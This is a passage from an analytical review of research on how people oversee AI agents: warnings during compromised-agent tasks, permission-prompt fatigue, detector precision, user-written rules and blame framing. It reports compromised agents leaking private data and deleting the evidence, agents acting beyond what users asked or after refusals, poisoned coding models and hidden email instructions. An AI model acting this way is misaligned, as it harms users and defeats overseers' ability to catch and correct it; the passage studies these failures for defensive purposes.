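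The results mostly looked like finished work. One agent promoted the wrong candidate, another copied a health detail into an unrelated flight booking, and the fare agent overstated a rival company's price. The email agent sent private information to a stranger and deleted the evidence.

Almost all of the participants had used AI agents before, and 89 percent had a degree. Before the tasks, 76 percent said they often or always double-checked AI output. For each task, participants reported on a questionnaire whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's work, and those who answered "yes" or "unsure" described what it was.

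### From "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?"

Li and colleagues argue that people ask a different question once they have delegated a job. Someone who gets an unexpected email may wonder "Is this safe?" because a stranger sent it, but someone waiting for an agent's result asks "Is this done?" The answer is usually yes even when the agent is compromised, because it still finishes the job.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular AI users that fit this account. One said they didn't look closely at an agent's work "unless it is not working". Another said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Relying on an agent's good record makes some sense when the agent is sound, but the record is no longer evidence that its work can be trusted once somebody has compromised it.

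*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), an older experiment, compared different amounts of delegation. Researchers trained a coding model to suggest unsafe code, then gave 30 professional developers three short jobs with four opportunities for a security flaw. Ten developers used a tool that completed lines as they typed, ten used one that wrote whole passages from a description in English, and ten had no AI tool. The line-completion group accepted the planted flaw in 13 of 40 cases and the whole-passage group in 33 of 40.

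So people who delegated more accepted more, but the second tool also supplied more of the code. Not all the flaws came from the attack. Nine of the ten developers without a tool wrote an unsafe database query themselves, which suggests that many people would have missed that flaw whatever question they were asking.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared how often 22 people noticed manipulative website designs when working alone and when overseeing an agent. Each of the 16 websites contained one manipulation, such as a pre-ticked box or an extra item slipped into the shopping cart. The participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing the other eight. They could pause or skip a recording if they disagreed with the agent. When asked whether they had been aware of a manipulation, they answered "no" 59 percent of the time after working alone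 and 66 percent after overseeing the agent. Several had looked only at the product that Operator picked.

Participants nevertheless avoided more of the tricks with the agent, averaging 85 percent across the 16 designs while overseeing it and 72 percent alone. The paper reports that oversight helped in 14 tasks, but its table shows higher avoidance in ten, no change in four and lower avoidance in two. Much of the improvement is due to the agent, Operator, since in earlier tests it had avoided 11 of the tricks unaided and stopped to ask the user about the other five. People can therefore be safer with a sound agent even if they pay less attention, but they lose that protection if the agent is compromised.

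These results describe how people handled compromised helpers, but they can't show that presenting the software as a helper made people less careful. HAT-Lab's agents had names like DoctorAgent and SecretaryAgent, and no group used the same software under a name like "form scorer" or "booking tool". Nobody did the tasks without an agent either.

### Three kinds of warning

Everyone in HAT-Lab got one of three warnings: a notice at the start, a small reminder beside every reply, or an alert that appeared with suspicious output and stopped the user's work until they acknowledged it.

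| Warning | Group size in the text | Group size in the tables | Noticed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 101 | 183 | 8.6% |
| Constant reminder | 103 | 60 | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 99 | 60 | 25.0% |

Li and colleagues present the last column as shares of participants, but the numbers only make sense as shares of tasks. In the alert group, for example, the paper reports that 26.5 percent of the 39 people without technical expertise noticed something. That would be 10.3 people, whereas 31 of their 117 tasks is 26.5 percent. Across all groups, 85 of the 303 participants (28 percent) noticed something in at least one task. Most participants noticed nothing, but the often-quoted 8.6 percent understates how many did.

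The two sets of group sizes can't both be right. Groups of 103 and 99 cannot produce rates of 20.0 and 25.0 percent, whether one counts people or tasks, so the sizes in the tables are probably correct. But an even three-way random assignment would almost never put 183 of 303 people in one group. The researchers may have used unequal odds on purpose, which would be harmless. If they instead tested many of the first group separately, the groups may have differed in ways other than the warning.

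Assuming the groups are comparable, the reminder and the alert both did better than the starting notice by more than chance would explain, even after accounting for each person doing three tasks. People noticed something in 45 of 180 tasks with the alert and 36 of 180 with the reminder, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The study supports warning people during the work, but it doesn't establish that interrupting them is better than a quiet reminder. The starting notice had little chance to work, since only 24 percent of the people who got it said they had seen it.

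Counting "unsure" as noticing raises all three rates. It also favors the alert, because people who have just been interrupted by a security warning have a reason to report something unusual even if they can't find anything wrong. By the stricter measure, people correctly described the attack in 2.7 percent of tasks with the starting notice and 17.2 percent with the alert. Based on the group sizes in the tables, about a third of those who noticed something after the starting notice could explain it, compared with about two-thirds after the alert. So the alert seems to have done more than make people nervous, unless its wording gave them the answer.

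The questionnaires may have affected the results too. On each form, participants wrote what they had noticed, then read about the attack and said how serious they thought it was. If they filled in each form right after its task, they knew to expect attacks in the second and third tasks, but if they filled in all the forms at the end, they were answering from memory.

Participants gave the medical attack the highest severity rating, 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it in only 7.3 percent of cases. They gave that rating after learning of the attack, so it doesn't show what they understood while they were working. This also undermines Li and colleagues' conclusion that there is an "awareness-action gap", in which people know a task is risky and don't act on it.

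### How hard the work is to check

The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others.

| Task | Noticed with starting notice | Noticed with alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Travel planning | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues explain the pattern by the effort of checking. An alert helps only if people can then find evidence of the problem. After an alert, a person can reread a cover letter or look up the sources for a search answer. But to catch the false fare, a person would have had to find the rival company's real price, and in the email task, the agent had deleted the messages that would have exposed it.

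This explanation is plausible and useful to designers, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results and did not measure how long checking took. The samples are also small. If the 60 people in the alert group were split evenly among the three sets of tasks, about 20 did each set, so roughly ten people noticed the bad search answer and three noticed the false fare. The rise for travel planning could easily be due to chance. A direct test would show every participant the same false fare and give half of them a link to the rival's price list.

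Time spent did matter in a related experiment. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Two tasks contained a silent defect, meaning the agent's code was wrong but passed the automatic checks. People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects that had a result. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Their confidence was a poor guide, because they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the missed cases.

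### Alerts when most work is harmless

Every HAT-Lab task contained an attack. The only harmless cases would have been those in which the attack failed, which happened about 1 percent of the time in the researchers' advance tests. A participant who always answered "yes, something was unusual" would have got a perfect score. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a *signal detection task*, in which people have to separate signs of trouble from everything else. HAT-Lab measured whether people noticed attacks but not how often they raised false alarms, so it can't show whether the alert helped people doubt the agent at the right times or just made them doubt it more.

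The alert also had an unrealistic advantage, since it appeared only when an attack was under way. A real product would need software to decide when to show it, and that software makes mistakes. When attacks are rare, most alerts are false, just as most refusals were in the email assistant example. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, calculated how bad this gets for several detectors. The precision of a detector's alerts is

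precision = *πh* / (*πh* + (1 − *π*)*f*),

where *π* is the share of sessions under attack, *h* is the share of attacked sessions that the detector flags, and *f* is the share of harmless sessions that it flags.

If attackers hijack 20 of 1,000 sessions, and a detector flags 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest, it raises 16 correct alerts and 196 false ones, so about 12 of every 13 alerts are wrong. Abbasi and colleagues found almost exactly this ratio for one of their trained detectors. At a 2 percent attack rate, 7.6 percent of its alerts were correct. They also tested a published monitor that uses a language model to judge each action. With one of the two models they tried, 9.6 percent of its alerts were correct. Standard evaluations hide the problem because attacks or other anomalies make up 16 to 86 percent of their test cases.

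HAT-Lab's 25 percent figure therefore comes from unusually favorable conditions for an alert. People who had already dismissed a dozen false alerts would probably take the next one less seriously, as they do with repeated approval requests.

Even a correct warning may not keep people careful for long. Two of the six tasks in Dissanayake's experiment contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail visibly. People caught a silent defect 12 times out of 24 when it came in the task right after one of these failures, but only once in 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the difference is barely significant by the most suitable test (p = 0.046), so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

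### Warnings that raise trust

Li and colleagues report that HAT-Lab participants who missed the attacks often said they trusted AI more after being warned about it. This was more marked with the reminder or the alert than with the starting notice. One participant wrote that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". The researchers think these participants took the warnings as a sign of a careful system.

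That can be reasonable. A building with working smoke alarms is safer than one without and deserves more trust, provided that people respond when an alarm goes off. In HAT-Lab, these participants received a warning during a real attack but reported nothing wrong.

But the comparison can't show that the warnings caused the extra trust. Every group got some warning, so nobody knows how trust would have changed without one. The researchers also compared only people who had missed the attacks, and the warnings affected who missed them. People who missed an attack despite an interrupting alert may have been more trusting, or less attentive, from the start.

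The same problem affects their claim that users valued being interrupted. In the alert group, people who missed the attacks despite the alert rated the experience as more pleasant (4.59 out of 5) than those who noticed one (3.96).

Other evidence for this effect is weak. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people rate short pieces of advice, some with a disclaimer. In written comments, a few said that a disclaimer made the AI seem honest or aware of its limits. But Todkar doesn't compare trust in the AI texts with and without a disclaimer. The ratings of how much the disclaimer influenced people are also hard to trust, because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.26 for a banner at the top.

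### Do experts notice less?

Li and colleagues also report an "Expert's Paradox", in which people with advanced technical expertise noticed fewer attacks than other participants did. They suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of the work and take for granted that the agent produced it properly. The percentages and group sizes in their tables correspond to these counts of tasks:

| Warning | Technical experts noticed | Others noticed |
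|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 14 of 207 (6.8%) | 33 of 342 (9.6%) |
| Constant reminder | 16 of 87 (18.4%) | 20 of 93 (21.5%) |
| Interrupting alert | 14 of 63 (22.2%) | 31 of 117 (26.5%) |

The experts did slightly worse under all three warnings, but a test that compares experts with others under each warning and combines the results gives a p-value of about 0.17. Even that overstates the evidence, because the test treats one person's three tasks as if three different people had done them.

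The most striking gap was in choosing a software package, where none of the experts noticed the attack and 8.1 percent of the others did. That percentage fits 3 people out of 37, so the gap may come from just three people. The experts may also have faced a different mix of attacks, because the paper says in one place that participants received sets of tasks at random, and in another that people with relevant backgrounds received the set with the medical and coding tasks.

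Better evidence links more education to noticing fewer attacks. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6 percent of attacks, compared with 10.7 percent for everyone else (p = 0.0028). This test also seems to have counted tasks rather than people, which makes the p-value too small. The degrees could be in any subject, so they don't measure technical expertise.

By contrast, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people with more programming skill resolved more silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7 percent, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the overall trend was significant (p = 0.041). Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The defects were planted errors rather than attacks, and people could find them by reading or testing the code, so skill should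 help more there than when an agent has hidden what it did.

Security specialists were not consistently better than other developers at rejecting flaws suggested by poisoned coding tools. With the tool that completed lines, the four specialists accepted 9 of 16 planted flaws, while the six other developers accepted 4 of 24. With the tool that wrote whole passages, the specialists accepted 11 of 16 and the others 22 of 24. Four specialists per group are too few to show whether expertise helps or hurts, but even these developers, who worked in cybersecurity, accepted more than half of the unsafe suggestions.

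## How people answer an agent's permission requests

Outside experiments like HAT-Lab, an agent's interruptions are mostly permission requests, and nearly all of these are for harmless steps. A request for a harmful step can look just as routine, and it may come after a hundred others.

### One request, three answers

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to get a downloaded project running. The agent reads the project's files and proposes running a setup script with the command "python3 setup.py". Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, would originally have asked the programmer for permission first. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it asked by default before every file change and shell command.

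If a programmer approves an agent's request to run a script, the script runs and the agent moves on to its next step, where it may ask again. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that the script can contain any code, even though the permission prompt seems routine.

The programmer can instead give blanket permission by choosing "don't ask again", writing a rule that allows all Python commands, or turning the prompts off. Allowing all Python commands is almost as broad as turning the prompts off, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger.

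After a refusal, the agent usually looks for another way to finish the job. That is often what the user wants, but "no" can mean "not with this command" or "don't do this at all". One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stopped asking and kept working after several of its requests were refused. The programmer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected those refusals.

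A phone app's single request to use the camera is easier to answer than an agent's request, because the camera is one familiar thing. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Yuhao Wu and colleagues explain why phone permission methods suit agents badly. Asking at installation works only if the developer knows what the app will need, but an agent's needs emerge during the job. Asking at the moment of use works on phones because apps need only a handful of resources, whereas an agent may need several pieces of data for one job. The researchers had a language model draft 65 sample jobs, which they then reviewed. Those jobs involved 142 types of data.

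### What programmers say they do

For their main study, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| Answer | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
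| Would never grant administrator access | 56.1% |
| Would never grant access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |

The first three answers add up to more than 100 percent because respondents could choose several. Their answers also varied with the question. In another part of the survey, 70.1 percent said they paid close attention to permissions, far more than the 47.7 percent who said they read requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people have become less careful than the survey shows, since respondents were reporting on themselves.

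The interviews suggest two reasons for the decline. One is habituation. An interviewee who had worried about permissions at first "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar. The other is *approval fatigue*, or tiredness from making so many decisions. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Varying the prompts might reduce habituation, but users would still tire unless they had fewer decisions to make.

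People who approve by default can still have a threat model, as the limits in the table show. Some interviewees gave blanket approval but kept certain commands, credentials or sensitive code off-limits. Attention also varied with risk, as 76.6 percent of respondents checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

These limits may be weaker in practice than in survey answers. Almost everyone (98.1 percent) was more willing to grant read-only access. Such access changes nothing, but an agent that can read a whole project folder can also read a password stored there. Someone who sincerely refuses to share sensitive data could still approve a request that exposes it. Participants answered questions about categories of access, not real prompts, where they would have to recognize the category themselves.

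### What a 93 percent approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission prompts, a figure researchers often cite. Anthropic's newer article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97 percent.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 are harmful, a perfect judge would still approve 99 percent. Two users who each refuse 70 of those requests would both approve 93 percent, but one might catch all 10 harmful requests and wrongly refuse 60 harmless ones, while the other refuses at random and catches fewer than one harmful request on average.

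To tell these users apart, researchers have to know which requests are harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

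The 13.6 percent refusal rate for dangerous prompts is much better evidence of poor inspection than the approval rate. Ordinary users refuse about 3 percent of all prompts, which suggests that people are slightly able to tell dangerous prompts from safe ones. Subtracting the 3 percent from the 13.6 percent gives a score of about 0.11, where a perfect judge would score 1. This calculation is rough because the two rates come from different groups of people.

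The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, since the code wasn't theirs and they knew they were taking part in a study. The drop over the session fits habituation, but Anthropic doesn't report assigning the dangerous prompt's position at random, so testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most prompts with automatic review.

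The same article reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Users may reject a plan just because they want the task done differently, so this figure doesn't measure suspicion. But it shows that people who approve individual commands with little scrutiny will object when the question is about what they want done.

Many users stop answering permission prompts individually. Anthropic found that 62 percent had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports involving agents and files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports, the user had approved actions automatically, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. Such reports leave out sessions in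 which blanket approval caused no trouble, so they can't show how risky it is.

### Data that an agent seems to need

Wu and colleagues studied requests for personal data rather than requests to run commands. They analyzed answers from 203 people, who each imagined training a personal assistant and made 20 decisions about sharing data with its tools. For each decision, participants could share or refuse, either this time or always. A quarter of the decisions included data the job didn't require.

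Participants chose "always share" far more often for entertainment data (55.6 percent) than for financial data (22.2 percent). Older people chose it less often, and people more familiar with AI shared more. Sensitive data could also make people too cautious. They withheld Social Security numbers about 46 percent of the time when a job needed them.

Participants also picked out the data they thought the assistant would need. Combining those answers with their sharing decisions gives the following rates:

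| | Participant thought it was needed | Participant thought it was not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Job needed the data | 89% shared | 67% shared |
| Job did not need the data | 78% shared | 38% shared |

When people believed the assistant needed a piece of data, they shared it almost as readily when it was unnecessary as when it was necessary. At Harvard, a plausible reason to enter had a similar effect. But Wu and colleagues didn't assign these beliefs at random, and people who were more willing to share may also have been more likely to believe the assistant needed the data. The decisions were also hypothetical. The researchers had warned all participants that tools might collect too much, so people who get no such warning may share even more.

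### OpenClaw and the email to a professor

OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, can have much wider access than a coding agent. It runs on the user's computer and can execute commands, read and change files, browse the web and send messages. The security executive Ben Seri told Fortune (2026) that it has no rules.

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw for five tasks with invented documents. Most tasks were advisory, such as finding a payment deadline or comparing internship offers, but one was to draft and send an email to a professor. The students trusted the agent least on the email task (3.10 out of 5), and it was also the task where they most wanted the agent to ask first (4.65).

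Students sometimes regretted delegating a task even when they rated its result as successful, because the agent had acted without first showing them what it would do. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". They think the email to a professor worried students because it was both irreversible and visible to someone else. That is plausible, but no other task involved contacting another person, so the study can't separate the effect of those two features from the awkwardness of writing to a professor.

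These students wanted a say at the moment of action, but users make many decisions about a personal agent earlier. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts by people who had used OpenClaw or tried to. The classification covered which values each post raised, such as privacy or affordability, and whether the user felt OpenClaw had met them. Compared with their share of all posts, these values came up most around the conditions users set for a job, including what the agent could access, what it cost and when it had to ask.

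Posts about what the agent accomplished were mostly positive, with the value met in 67.7 percent, compared with 10.7 percent of posts about exposure to risk. People who write about risk usually do so because something worried them, so the lower figure doesn't measure how many users came to harm. Reddit users are also unlikely to be typical. Still, the posts suggest that a study of prompts alone would miss much of what people decide about access.

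### Rules written in advance

If people answer badly when an agent interrupts them, they might make better decisions in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

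One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and prompted participants about the other ten. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

| Method | Overreach blocked | Requests per person | Overreach approved when asked |
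|---|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Model screens actions first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| User writes rules first | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the screening model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all the necessary actions, so the people who blocked more overreach were not simply refusing everything.

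Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left them to decide on each request as it came up, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand. All the private-data requests that day were overreach, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking any legitimate request, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it.

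Part of the difference in approval rates may arise because people with a "never" rule didn't see those requests, which would leave a more permissive set of people answering. This can't explain the whole gap, because when every overreach action is counted, including those decided by rules, 60 percent went ahead in the rules group and 40 percent in the group that decided everything. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended. The result was similar without them, although that left only 16 people with rules.

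It is harder to say how much of the overreach was harmful. Thirty of the 34 people who decided on every action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. But participants also approved some actions to which they had answered "never" before the task. When their own "ask" rules later triggered requests for 56 such actions, they approved 24.

The experiment also offers some evidence about fatigue. The screening model removed eight harmless requests, and seven of the ten that remained were overreach. People who saw only those ten blocked no more of the overreach than people who saw all 18. However, the study took about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to build up.

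### Usefulness, fatigue and defaults against the label

None of these studies changed what the agent was called, yet approval varied widely within them. Claude Code users rejected plans 13 times as often as individual commands. Students wanted much more control over OpenClaw when it sent email than when it looked up a date. Wu's participants shared entertainment data more freely than financial data with the same imaginary assistant. The task, the perceived need and the kind of question explain these differences better than the label can.

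Defaults also matter because they determine which decisions people face. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Alexandra Michael and Franziska Roesner compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents, which they tested in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended either to ask constantly or to let a model decide in ways that users could hardly see or control. The Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, although it was set to "Needs approval". ChatGPT's agent mode, which worked in a remote browser, opened Gmail without any permission settings, while its ordinary chat mode asked before every such action.

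An early "yes" could also be hard to take back. Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to revoke folder access granted in an old session. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its Claude apps. Someone who starts using Claude Code today may never have chosen between approving each command and trusting the software. The access they give it is therefore weak evidence of their threat model, and even weaker evidence of how the word "assistant" affects it.

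This evidence better supports usefulness, fatigue and defaults as explanations, but it doesn't rule out the label. A helpful role could raise approval rates for all kinds of requests. If people approved 97 percent of requests from an "assistant" and 90 percent from a "script runner", no study of a single product would reveal the difference. The role could also make people think the software needs more access, because it seems natural for a helper to see everything.

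Anthropic's test with the swapped prompt would be a good way to find out whether the label changes people's answers. Researchers could call the same coding agent "your assistant" for half of the testers and "a command runner" for the rest, and place the dangerous command at a random point. With about 1,050 testers, they would have a good chance of detecting a drop from 14 to 8 percent in the share who refuse the dangerous command. They should also count refusals of ordinary commands, because the plainer name might just make people refuse more of everything.

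### Limiting access and making mistakes recoverable

Some protections, such as limiting an agent's access to a single folder, work even when nobody is paying attention. An interviewee in Salerno's study asked an agent to change one project but gave it access to a whole workspace, and it changed other projects too. Limiting its access to that one project would have prevented this without any prompts. The agent could still have made unwanted changes inside the project, so limiting access only partly substitutes for understanding the task.

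Tight limits can also block useful work. In Yan's simulated day, a "never" rule for private data would have stopped only overreach, but a "never" rule for spending would have blocked necessary purchases as well. A rule that allowed only the airport ride would do better, though Yan did not test rules that specific. Many people may also be unable to set up technical limits. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) argues that people without system administration experience often can't apply the recommended protections even when they understand them.

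A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that keeps an agent away from the rest of the computer. In Salerno's survey, 82.2 percent of respondents were more willing to grant permissions in a controlled or isolated environment, and several interviewees said they paid less attention there. That is reasonable as long as the environment stays isolated. But Anthropic notes that sandboxes take work to maintain because each new capability needs configuring, and that any task that needs network access breaks the isolation. So a sandbox suits code testing better than an email assistant, which needs network access to be useful.

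Making actions reversible limits the damage from a bad approval. Programmers already do this with backups and version control, which keeps earlier copies of their files. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission requests should show whether an action can be undone, and Yan suggests giving users a short countdown to cancel a reversible action. These studies did not test either idea. Some actions, such as revealing a password to a stranger, can't be undone.

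### Asking less often, and at better times

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out when an agent should stop for confirmation. The chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps. If an agent gets each step right 87.5 percent of the time, it completes eight steps without a mistake in only about 34 percent of attempts (0.875⁸). Checking every step is slow, but checking only at the end can mean redoing almost everything. Their model chooses stopping points that minimize the expected total time spent checking, finding the error and repeating the work.

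In an experiment with 48 people, confirmation during the task cut the average completion time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred it to checking at the end. Almost all the time saved came from tasks with early mistakes, which people finished about 29 percent faster. When the mistake came late, the extra stops made people 4.5 percent slower.

These results concern time and preference, not protection from harm. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so participants had reason to look closely, unlike someone facing hundreds of harmless prompts. The model also depends on the agent being able to redo a bad step. If a step sends an email or deletes the only copy of a file, the check has to come first, however long that takes. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory stops for such actions.

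*PrivWeb* tested an add-on that follows this principle for personal data. It pauses a web agent only when the page contains highly sensitive information and handles the rest in a side panel. The 14 users in the study perceived less privacy risk with it than with two simpler versions, and reported no extra mental effort. But lower perceived risk does not necessarily mean better decisions. The add-on detected private information with an average accuracy of 75.4 percent, so people may have felt safer than they were.

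Automatic review reduces requests the most. Anthropic's reviewing model blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw. An earlier version blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be about 9 to 30 percent. The sample also excludes overreach that nobody noticed, because the 52 cases came from sessions where somebody had refused the action or flagged it later.

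Even so, the reviewing model caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. Anthropic doesn't report how often people wrongly refuse harmless commands, so it's unclear whether the model also raises fewer false alarms than people do. Automatic review protects users by making most of their decisions for them, but it doesn't improve their judgment on the rest. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

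Wu and colleagues tried a different kind of automation, a model that predicts what each user would decide. Its predictions matched users' own choices 85.1 percent of the time, but people often shared data that a job didn't need, so an accurate prediction can repeat their mistakes. Salerno and colleagues warn that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. A system that learned from the testers who had clicked through 50 prompts would learn to approve nearly everything.

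## Blame and incident reports after an assistant fails

Most people learn about an AI system's failure from somebody's account of it, and the wording of that account may affect whom they blame. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested this with a story about a chatbot called Dr. A.I. that recommended a dangerous home cure for a common cold. Several people who followed the advice went to the hospital, and one died. The researchers recruited 157 students from psychology and linguistics classes at the University of South Carolina, then excluded 35 who did not finish or could not recall the main details. One version of the story presented the AI as an agent and the other as an instrument:

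| | AI as agent | AI as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Dr. A.I. became famous after a company, Health A.I., released it | Health A.I. became famous after creating Dr. A.I. |
| Purpose | It "tried to provide" good advice from what it "knew" about users | It "was designed to provide" good advice from the company's data |
| Failure | It "made an error when it recommended" the cure | The recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. |

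Petersen and Almor had a reason to expect an effect. In earlier research that they cite, readers blamed a woman more for a fire when the text had her toppling a candle than when "the candle toppled". They predicted that the agent wording would move responsibility toward the AI and away from the company. Students rated the responsibility of each party from 1 to 100, with these average results:

| Party | Agent wording (57 students) | Instrument wording (65 students) |
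|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The average blame ratings barely differ, and the company's was slightly higher with the agent wording, contrary to the prediction. Based on the published figures, the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference is about −5 to +11 points, so the agent wording is unlikely to have reduced average blame for the company by much. For the AI, the interval is wider, about −12 to +13 points.

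Many students rated the AI's responsibility at exactly 0, 50 or 100, so averages summarize the ratings only crudely. Petersen and Almor therefore used a model that relies only on the order of the ratings, and let the effect of the wording vary with how much experience students said they had with AI. Students with little experience, but not those with more, held the AI more responsible after the agent wording (p = 0.032 for the difference). The main effect of the wording on the AI's responsibility was not significant (p = 0.06), and nothing the researchers tested predicted how much students blamed the patients.

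The result for the company is harder to interpret. The paper concludes that all students blamed the company less after the agent wording, and that the effect was stronger in those with more experience. In that case, the model's values for the wording and for its interaction with experience should have the same sign, but the paper reports −2.01 and +2.42. If the model coded the two versions as it did for the AI's rating, the least experienced students blamed the company more after the agent wording and the most experienced blamed it less. That would fit the averages better and leave little support for the paper's warning that describing AI as an agent lets companies escape blame.

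The two stories differ in more than grammar. Only the agent version calls the advice an error, and only the instrument version mentions the company's data. Both end with families preparing to sue Health A.I., which may have drawn readers' attention to the company in either version. Both also call the software "Dr. A.I.", so the experiment varied the description of the failure but not the software's helpful title.

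### From noticing to reporting

Blame is the third of four steps that can follow a failure. Someone notices the failure, explains it, decides who is responsible, and reports it to someone who can act. Petersen and Almor's readers learned about the hospital cases from a story, so they didn't have to notice anything themselves. The researchers measured blame, as Wiles and colleagues did when managers divided accountability between themselves and an AI.

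People can stop after any step or skip some. In HAT-Lab, the study of compromised agents, many people who noticed something unusual could not identify the attack, but they could still have reported what they saw. Others stop at an explanation such as Summer Yue's "rookie mistake", which doesn't show how to change the software.

Whom users blame also doesn't predict in any obvious way whether they will report a failure. A person who blames the company may complain to it, or may expect a complaint to be useless and delete the app. A person who blames themselves may be too embarrassed to report the failure, or may warn others. A blame rating of 72 out of 100 for the company doesn't show which of these a user would do.

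### What "the assistant made a mistake" leaves out

Suppose an email assistant forwards bank statements to a stranger. "The assistant made a mistake" describes what its owner can see, and may fully explain the incident if the model picked the wrong address. But the owner could give the same description if someone had hidden instructions in an incoming email, if the vendor had turned on automatic forwarding by default, or if the owner had approved the forwarding a month earlier and forgotten.

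Each cause needs a different repair. The vendor could make the model check addresses more carefully. After an attack, the vendor would also need the malicious email and a way to warn other users. It has to change a bad default for everyone, including users who haven't noticed it. If the owner gave permission without understanding it, the vendor should look at the wording of the permission request.

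Security researchers sometimes combine these causes too. Ten of the 21 proposed systems in *How Agents Ask for Permission* assume an agent that is not malicious but can go wrong, either because an attacker manipulates it or because it hallucinates. This is the most common threat model in the paper. Combining the two causes makes sense for a permission system, which should stop the bad action either way, but it works badly for an incident report, because only the first involves an attacker who may try again elsewhere. Only one of the 21 systems treats the agent's provider as a possible adversary.

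A vendor's default can do harm even when the software works as designed. On 7 July 2026, Meta launched an image generator called Muse Image, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026). Anyone who knew the username of a public Instagram account could use it to make pictures of that person's face. Meta had turned the feature on for all public accounts and did not notify the people in the pictures. It removed the feature three days after the launch. The model had made the pictures that users asked for, so calling this a mistake by the AI would miss the cause.

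### Muse and the keyboard buyer

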